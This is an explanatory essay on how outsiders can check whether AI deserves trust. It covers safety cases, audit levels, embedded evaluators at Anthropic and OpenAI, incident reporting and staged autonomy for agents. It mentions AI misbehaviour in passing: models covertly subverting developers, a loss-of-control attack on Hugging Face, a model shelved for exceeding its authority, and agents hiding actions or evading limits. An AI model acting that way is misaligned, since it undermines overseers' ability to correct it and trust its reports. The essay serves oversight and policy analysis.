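| Deliberate expansion (5) | Tens of patients, then hundreds, then thousands | One city at a time | Sometimes a small group first, but often millions of users soon afterwards |
| Public approval (11) | A medicines regulator | A state regulator in some places, such as California | In the United States, usually the company decides |
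| Freedom to withdraw (13) | Patients can drop out | Passengers can, but pedestrians cannot | Users can, but the people they affect cannot |
| Repair or compensation (16) | Possible for most injuries, but not for deaths | The same, usually through insurance | Possible for small harms, but not for a pandemic |

The robotaxi pilot meets the conditions fairly well, though not as well as the drug trial, because nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent. A city council or state agency can decide for them, provided it has the power to end the pilot. Uber's test in Arizona met the conditions much less well, since the company had disabled the car's own emergency braking and left one bored employee to contain the risk.

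A frontier model does worst on the conditions about scale and stopping. Its developer could improve on both by releasing it first to a limited group and keeping the model on its own computers. This would contain many risks, but not those that arise inside the developer's systems, as the attack on Hugging Face did. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where an employee may be unable to withdraw from an experiment without giving up the job.

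### Would you board this aircraft?

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine boarding an aircraft after half its engineers had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. The image is still popular. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety gives passengers a similar warning before takeoff, and a reader's letter to The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), also uses the image.

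The aircraft analogy is right about the burden of proof. A passenger doesn't need to show that the aircraft will crash before refusing to board, and serious doubts among its builders are reason enough to stay on the ground. The analogy is too mild in one respect, because nobody can opt out of a disaster that kills everyone the way a passenger can refuse a flight.

The comparison with air travel is misleading in other ways. Aircraft engineers can base an estimate on millions of past flights, while AI researchers are guessing about systems that do not exist yet. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A passenger who stays behind loses only a trip, while a society that refused advanced AI might lose new medicines.

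The survey behind the image is weaker than the essay suggests. Harari and his co-authors wrote that half of the more than 700 leading researchers who answered a question about AI risk in 2022 put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* points out that only about 4% of the researchers who received the survey answered the question behind this claim. Another question, about extinction or loss of power from AI in general, had 149 answers, with a typical estimate of 5%.

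The critics are right about that question, but a broader one drew many more answers and gave a similar result. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, reports that 48% of 738 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. In a later survey of 2,778 respondents, the average estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% (IT Brew, 2024). People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply to either survey. Even a perfect sample would measure only opinion, because nobody has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction.

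Using 5% instead of 10% hardly strengthens the case for boarding. By Barnett's latest figures, someone who takes 1,000 flights in a lifetime has about a 1 in 13,700 chance of dying on one of them, and 5% is almost 700 times higher. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave 0.01% in a debate on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, although he later said he had made the number up on the spot. That is close to the risk from a lifetime of flying, but everyone would face it at once. The disagreement between 0.01% and 10% matters far more than the one between 5% and 10%, and no survey can settle it.

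### Approval before sale or payment after harm?

A company that wants to sell a medicine must first satisfy a regulator that the benefits outweigh the harms. Companies can sell most other products without such approval, but may have to pay if a product injures someone. People die under both rules, from delays in approval under the first and from injuries under the second.

Suppose that a new product would save 1,000 lives a year if it is good, but has a 10% chance of being bad. A bad product would kill 3,000 people a year until somebody noticed. A test that always catches a bad product takes two years. On average, testing first would cost

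0.9 × 1,000 × 2 = 1,800 lives.

If people noticed a bad product within three years, selling first would lead to 0.1 × 3,000 × 3, or 900, deaths and would be the better policy. If they took ten years to notice, it would lead to 3,000 deaths, and testing first would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show why approval suits products whose harm is slow to appear or hard to trace. A regulator may still be too cautious, because the families of people killed by a bad product know whom to blame, while the families of people who died during the delay may never know that the product could have helped.

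In the same debate, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that powerful AI should need approval. Its developer would have to convince independent experts that the harms were small enough, but could choose how to do so. Tegmark accepts that societies made cars and fire safer by learning from mistakes, but he thinks this stops being a good strategy once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs.

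Ball replied that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about an aircraft's parts, not for proof that it will never crash, and that nobody knows the equivalent facts for a general-purpose model. He also expects established businesses and professions to use an approval system to block useful AI, for example by demanding proof that a model will not put anyone out of work. He would let companies release AI, let courts deal with the harm, and turn the lessons into standards over a decade or more.

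But Ball concedes that liability works badly for the most extreme risks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but since the company can lose no more than it is worth, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

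Liability is more promising for ordinary harms. The newsletter decadeseven compares AI with cars, whose makers pay when a foreseeable defect injures someone and a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury. Insurers could add pressure by charging careless developers more. But US courts have not settled whether every AI system counts as a product under product liability law. In 2025, a federal judge allowed claims about the design of a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. California has stopped defendants from avoiding liability just by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

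The two burdens of proof can work together. Courts can handle cases where a refund agent loses a customer's money, but a model that might help someone start a pandemic should need approval before release. Ball's views have moved slightly in this direction. He opposed a California bill on extreme AI risks in 2024 but supported a narrower one the next year, after OpenAI's o1 showed that models that reason step by step were much better at biology and hacking.

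### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a short statement that puts the whole burden of proof on developers. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

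The conditions resemble van de Poel's demands for prior testing and democratic approval. Ball objected to the Statement on several grounds:

- Nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for a law. A clumsy definition could ban a system that solved mathematics and sped up science without endangering anyone.
- Researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
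- If governments let one approved group do that research, the group would have a dangerous monopoly.
- A ban would require international cooperation, which he doubts governments could achieve.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on the blog thezvi, collects several replies. Tegmark said that people were right to call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander defended statements that show how many people share a concern and leave the details for later. In the blog's view, nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, so the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. One reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions.

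Ball's second objection is the most serious because it raises the most extreme form of the problem that some evidence comes only from use. Developers can reduce this problem by studying weaker models and testing parts of a system in isolation, but they cannot remove it. Still, if the only way to learn whether an experiment would kill everyone is to run it, that is a reason not to run it. The third and fourth objections concern the drawbacks of enforcing a ban, and a government could accept the Statement's aim but still decide that those drawbacks were too great.

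Few technologies needed this kind of permission because few could have killed everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

### Can trust come first?

People sometimes trust someone before there is good evidence that the person is trustworthy, hoping that being trusted will make them so. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, gives the example of leaving a 16-year-old nephew with no record of responsibility in charge of your house and pets for a weekend, when you could have asked a reliable friend.

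Philosophers disagree about such cases. Pamela Hieronymi thinks this is not full trust, because you do not believe that the nephew will do the job. Karen Frost-Arnold thinks it is enough that you plan on the assumption that he will. Karen Jones thinks you believe he ought to do it, without being optimistic that he will. Carter gives counterexamples to all three. Against Frost-Arnold, he imagines someone who lends a car to a teenager and buys extra insurance. The lender is not planning on the car's safe return, but still trusts the teenager. Hiring people to ride along would be different, because it would make a failure less likely instead of softening its effects.

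So a government could trust an AI company in this way and still require it to carry insurance. Some people at the company might work harder to deserve the public's confidence. But the FAA left most of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and Boeing apparently never told the agency about an alarming simulator test. One case proves little, but it shows that a company under commercial pressure may take advantage of the trust it is given.

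The two cases also differ morally, because you risk your own house when you leave it with your nephew, whereas a government that trusts a company in advance risks other people's lives. The government would need those people's approval and a way to withdraw its trust before much harm was done.

Therapeutic trust makes no sense for a boiler, which works the same way whether or not anyone trusts it. An AI model may behave differently when told that its users trust it, but a change in one conversation is not a lasting improvement in character. Developers change a model's later behaviour mainly by training it, and they can do this without giving it access to anything valuable. If Bostrom is right, an agent with harmful goals would also have a reason to behave well when trusted, since this could earn it more freedom.

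### Does the public accept the present arrangement?

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll of Americans with the Statement. Hardin reports that only 5% supported the current unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation. The poll also found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The institute campaigns for these policies, so an independent pollster should repeat the questions. Tegmark also overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That 95% may include people with no opinion and people who dislike unregulated development but do not object to superintelligence itself.

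Public attitudes may also change with experience. Few US drivers in AAA's survey trusted self-driving cars, yet Waymo has found plenty of willing passengers. Those passengers chose to ride, but people don't agree to the development of superintelligence by using a chatbot, and people who use neither self-driving cars nor chatbots haven't agreed to the risks of either.

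## What would let outsiders check that AI has earned trust?

Outsiders could check whether AI has earned trust if developers made precise claims about each system, let independent people test them, and reported what went wrong. Some of this existed by December 2026. Outside researchers were working inside Anthropic, and others had agreements to work inside OpenAI, but the companies had chosen these researchers and negotiated their terms. The European Union can order a model off its market, whereas most American measures rely on publicity, fines or the developer's own decision.

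### A safety case for a refund agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

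Suppose that an airline wants its refund agent to pay customers without an employee's approval. It expects 30,000 requests in the next three months, and the agent can pay at most $200 on each. The airline's main claim is that wrong payments over this period will cost it no more than $6,000 on average. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong payment exceeds $200 | The payment system blocks larger sums, and outside engineers failed to get around the block | The agent can split a refund into several payments, or issue vouchers that the block does not cover |
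| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests lead to a wrong payment | Staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen requests and found no wrong payment | Staff overlook errors, holidays bring unfamiliar requests, or the supplier updates the model |
| Staff would notice within a day if errors became common | Staff caught 19 of 20 planted errors on the day they appeared | Staff become complacent, or nobody checks at weekends |

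By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without an error support the second claim with 95% confidence. The argument then multiplies the first two limits by the number of requests:

30,000 × 1/1,000 × $200 = $6,000.

If staff notice only half of the wrong payments, the true error rate could be twice as high, and the limit rises to $12,000. If the agent can split refunds, there is no limit on the cost of a single error, so the whole argument fails. The third claim matters because it limits how long the airline would keep relying on the other two after they stopped being true.

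The case also doesn't cover wrongful refusals, and evidence about wrong payments can't rule them out. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the main claim. The airline chose a claim that protects its own money, but its customers would also want one about wrongful refusals. Outsiders therefore need to examine which claims a company has chosen as well as how well it supports them.

Lee and colleagues explain why such arguments are harder to make for AI than for older machines. Nobody designs most of a model's behaviour, and people often judge an AI system against an existing service that nobody certified. A company that builds a product on another company's model also may not control when that model changes. The airline's safety case should therefore name the model version it covers and expire when the supplier replaces that version.

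OpenAI has begun to put claims like these in front of outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four that Apollo Research will examine, all of them about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
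4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitors would miss a model's plan to subvert them, detecting no attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

### Arguing for a decision already made

Nancy Leveson, the system safety engineer, has criticised safety cases because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

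In September 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

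An AI company that has announced a launch date is under similar pressure. Its staff could write an excellent safety case without having been free to conclude that the model was unsafe. It would help if the company wrote down what would defeat each claim before running the tests, and paid a separate team to look for those defeaters. Neither precaution works if managers ignore the team's findings, which is one reason to bring in people the company does not employ.

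### Four levels of audit

A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's systems and claims by people the developer does not control. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
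| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months, with queries to versions of one system and some internal information | Undisclosed systems, or a gap between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to important systems, records, safety cases and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
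| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computer chips | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

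The cost estimates are rough guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company deliberately hiding something.

An auditor can also be right about one system and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

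- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Safe parts combine into an unsafe system.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can steal the model from a poorly guarded research computer.

The attack on Hugging Face came from inside a developer's research systems, so an audit of that developer's public products could have missed the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

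*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. All three organisations examine AI developers, so they stand to gain from more auditing. The four levels are just as useful despite this, but governments should get other opinions on whether the benefits justify the cost.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

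Under the failed steamboat law of 1838, boat owners paid the inspectors who examined their boilers. An AI auditor who depends on a developer's fees has the same reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would forbid companies from paying their own auditors at the third level and above. They would require auditors at the second level to earn money from several sources and wait before taking a job with a company they had examined.

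One proposal is a public "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the firms auditing American listed companies. It would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, developers could shop around for the most agreeable auditor.

Donations can also pay for audits. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. This money can free an auditor from needing a developer's fees, but the auditor still needs the developer to grant access. Experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

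Some arrangements are closer to consulting than auditing. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than an audit would, because Goodfire's task is to help OpenAI rather than to judge it.

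### Are the promised evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By December Anthropic had done this with one organisation, while OpenAI had agreed to a narrower arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public.

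METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, with less access. For a pilot review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. Its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of a report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider who works this way has to know what to ask for, while someone who works in the office and can search internal systems may find a document that nobody thought to mention.

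Anthropic compares METR's access to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous because a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the inspectors, while Anthropic could end its agreement with METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

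OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that its evaluators are Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

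These evaluators will see unreleased models and training data that outsiders have rarely seen, but they will have far less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

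Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or its evaluators establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the evaluators find the gap in the records, they can report it. If they can't find it and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report only that OpenAI refused and how this limits their conclusions.

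According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but correctly concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. Still, an evaluator who can examine a training run and publish an unfavourable conclusion is a real improvement on one who sees only the finished product.

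### When audits become a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often check whether an organisation has the right procedures instead of whether its work is any good. People can then follow the rules and sign the forms without learning whether the work is good. Hiring outsiders does not always prevent this. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but the official review found that QinetiQ had failed to do that job properly.

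Advocates of AI audits share this worry. Brundage and colleagues warn against a "checkbox exercise", and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation's own kind of work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

A favourable audit is worth only as much as the audit's ability to catch a bad system. Suppose that people think there is an 80% chance that a model is safe enough, and that an auditor passes 95% of safe models. The value of a pass depends on how many unsafe models the auditor also passes:

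| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is safe after it passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 95% |

The audit in the first row has cost perhaps a million dollars, and the public has learned almost nothing from it. Yet its published report could look as thorough as one from the auditor in the last row.

Outsiders can check whether auditors catch problems by testing them. A regulator could ask a developer to prepare a model with a hidden fault, or a set of records with a missing week, and see how many auditors notice. Airports test their luggage screeners in a similar way. Publishing how often audits end in a failure or a delayed release would also help. An auditor who has never failed a client may have had only good ones, but outsiders would have reason to look more closely.

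The objection that audits can be empty rituals is a strong reason to distrust audits that nobody has tested, but it does not show that audits are useless. The 1852 steamboat law kept inspections but required every boiler to undergo a pressure test that a weak boiler would fail.

### What happens to reports of failures?

Developers in some places must now report their worst AI failures to a government, but the public learns little from these reports, and many near misses don't have to be reported.

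California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The voluntary code that helps companies comply sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline from January 2027.

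The definitions leave out a lot. In California a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face met this definition, since it injured nobody and began during a test. California's reports are also confidential, although the state must publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027.

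In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but if even half are true, the public had heard of only a small part of what went wrong.

As with Tesla's robotaxis, a count of incidents means little without a measure of use. A company that reports more incidents than its rivals may be more dangerous, or it may have better monitoring. Regulators can't tell which unless they also know how many tasks the company's agents attempted and how the company looked for failures.

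To check that their proposed audits covered the right risks, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Such collections depend heavily on news reports, so they miss most failures that stay inside a company. Pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses confidentially, and AI engineers would need similar protection before anyone could expect them to do the same.

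### Who could stop a release?

In practice, the developer usually makes this decision. The table lists the main pledges and laws of 2026:

| Measure | Binding? | Who checks? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No | Anthropic, with outside reviews | Only if Anthropic decides to |
| OpenAI's internal tests | No | OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI decides to |
| Embedded evaluators | By contract only | Organisations the developer has accepted | No, but they can publish |
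| White House accord | No | Outside auditors or evaluators | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State officials | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes | Outside auditors | Not through an audit alone |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Developers could choose to take part | Private bodies with state approval | No, but developers could lose legal protection |
| California's AB 1405 | For auditors, not developers | A state agency | No |
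| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission | Yes, within the EU |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a voluntary promise can weaken. The company first published it in 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped an early commitment to define its next level of safeguards, including the warning signs for it, before reaching the current one. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy and disclosed its changes.

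A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to press reports at the time, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The best argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones lead AI development. But people most need a company to keep such a promise when it faces competition. Although the commitment is weaker, the public now gets more information, because the new policy requires regular risk reports, which outsiders such as METR have reviewed.

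OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October launch after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell, so the tests were more than a formality. But when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, customers had to take its word that the new model was better in this respect, because OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the results.

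Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing is still done inside the companies that develop the models.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside evaluation. The accord has no legal force, but it has had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its new evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord. A company may keep a voluntary promise if it fears that breaking it will bring stricter rules, but only while that threat is believable.

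Illinois legally requires audits, so a developer can't avoid them by not inviting auditors. But an audit only produces findings, and someone else needs the power to act on them.

The two California bills concern the people who check AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in court if their models later hurt someone. This would encourage developers to submit to checks, but it could also encourage them to seek the most lenient certifier, so the state would need to withdraw its approval from bad ones. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

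The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model. Its powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they may do little about a dangerous agent that a company uses only in an American laboratory.

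### Widening autonomy in steps

Even a perfect audit would not settle how much an AI agent should be allowed to do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic commits to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". The company expects to gradually widen the range of actions that AI may take on its own as people gain confidence in AI's values and behaviour. It treats giving AI irrevocable power over important matters as a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now.

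Until then, the constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, though it may disagree and object openly. The reasoning resembles the idea of well-placed trust. Even if a model has good values, people can't yet verify that, so it should behave in a way they can reasonably trust on the evidence they have. Anthropic also accepts that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, because Anthropic trained Claude on it.

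The constitution gives a direction for extending AI's freedom but does not specify how much evidence would justify each new freedom, and Anthropic itself would judge whether the evidence was good enough. A usable plan needs tests for entering each stage, limits on what the AI may do during it, and conditions for returning to an earlier stage.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, offers a scale that can help with the entry tests. It rates how well people understand a system's performance, not how good that performance is. At the second of its four levels, people know how the system does on a similar task. At the third, they have tested it systematically on the actual task and estimated the uncertainty. At the fourth, they have also measured how well people do their work with its help. An agent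 could start drafting refunds for approval at the second level, but it should reach the third before it pays anyone by itself.

The airline's plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Test for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing, because staff approve every refund | It reaches a pass mark, set in advance, on old requests |
| Small payments | Pay up to $50 | Staff check 900 drafts for up to $50 and find no wrong payment |
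| Larger payments | Pay up to $200 | Staff check 3,000 drafts for $50–200 and find no wrong payment |
| Changing bookings | Nothing at first | This is a new task, so the agent starts again at drafting |

Staff keep approving the larger refunds during the second stage, so the agent builds a record on them before it can pay them itself. The payment limit then rises fourfold, roughly in line with the evidence, so the airline takes on little more risk per request. By the rule of three, 900 correct drafts support an error rate below 1 in 300, so wrong payments of up to $50 should cost at most about 17 cents per request on average. In the third stage, with an error rate below 1 in 1,000 and a limit of $200, they should cost at most about 20 cents.

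The conditions for moving back a stage should be just as definite. Suppose staff check 1,000 randomly chosen payments a month in the third stage, and the agent returns to the second stage if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent has about a 2% chance of being moved back unnecessarily in a given month. If the rate has risen to 1 in 100, the checks have about a 99% chance of catching the increase within the month.

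Other events should trigger a response without waiting for a monthly count:

- If the supplier changes the model, the agent goes back a stage until the new version has passed the tests.
- If staff miss too many planted errors, the airline stops expanding the agent's authority, because its records may be wrong.
- If the agent tries to get around a limit or hide an action, it loses the power to pay anyone until investigators find the cause.

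The last rule is strict because a single attempt to hide something casts doubt on the rest of the record. Someone outside the team that profits from the agent should be able to apply all these rules, since managers who have cut staff to save money will find it hard to reverse that decision.

This plan works for refunds because mistakes are small, fairly frequent and easy to reverse. An agent that runs a company's computer network needs a different plan, since it may recognise the entry tests and one mistake could be very expensive. The company could first let it read the network and suggest changes, then let it make reversible changes in one isolated part of the network. Irreversible changes should still need a person's approval, even after the agent has built up a long good record. The agent should also never control the backups, the logs or the accounts that people would need to shut it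 down, because the company can return to an earlier stage only while people control them.
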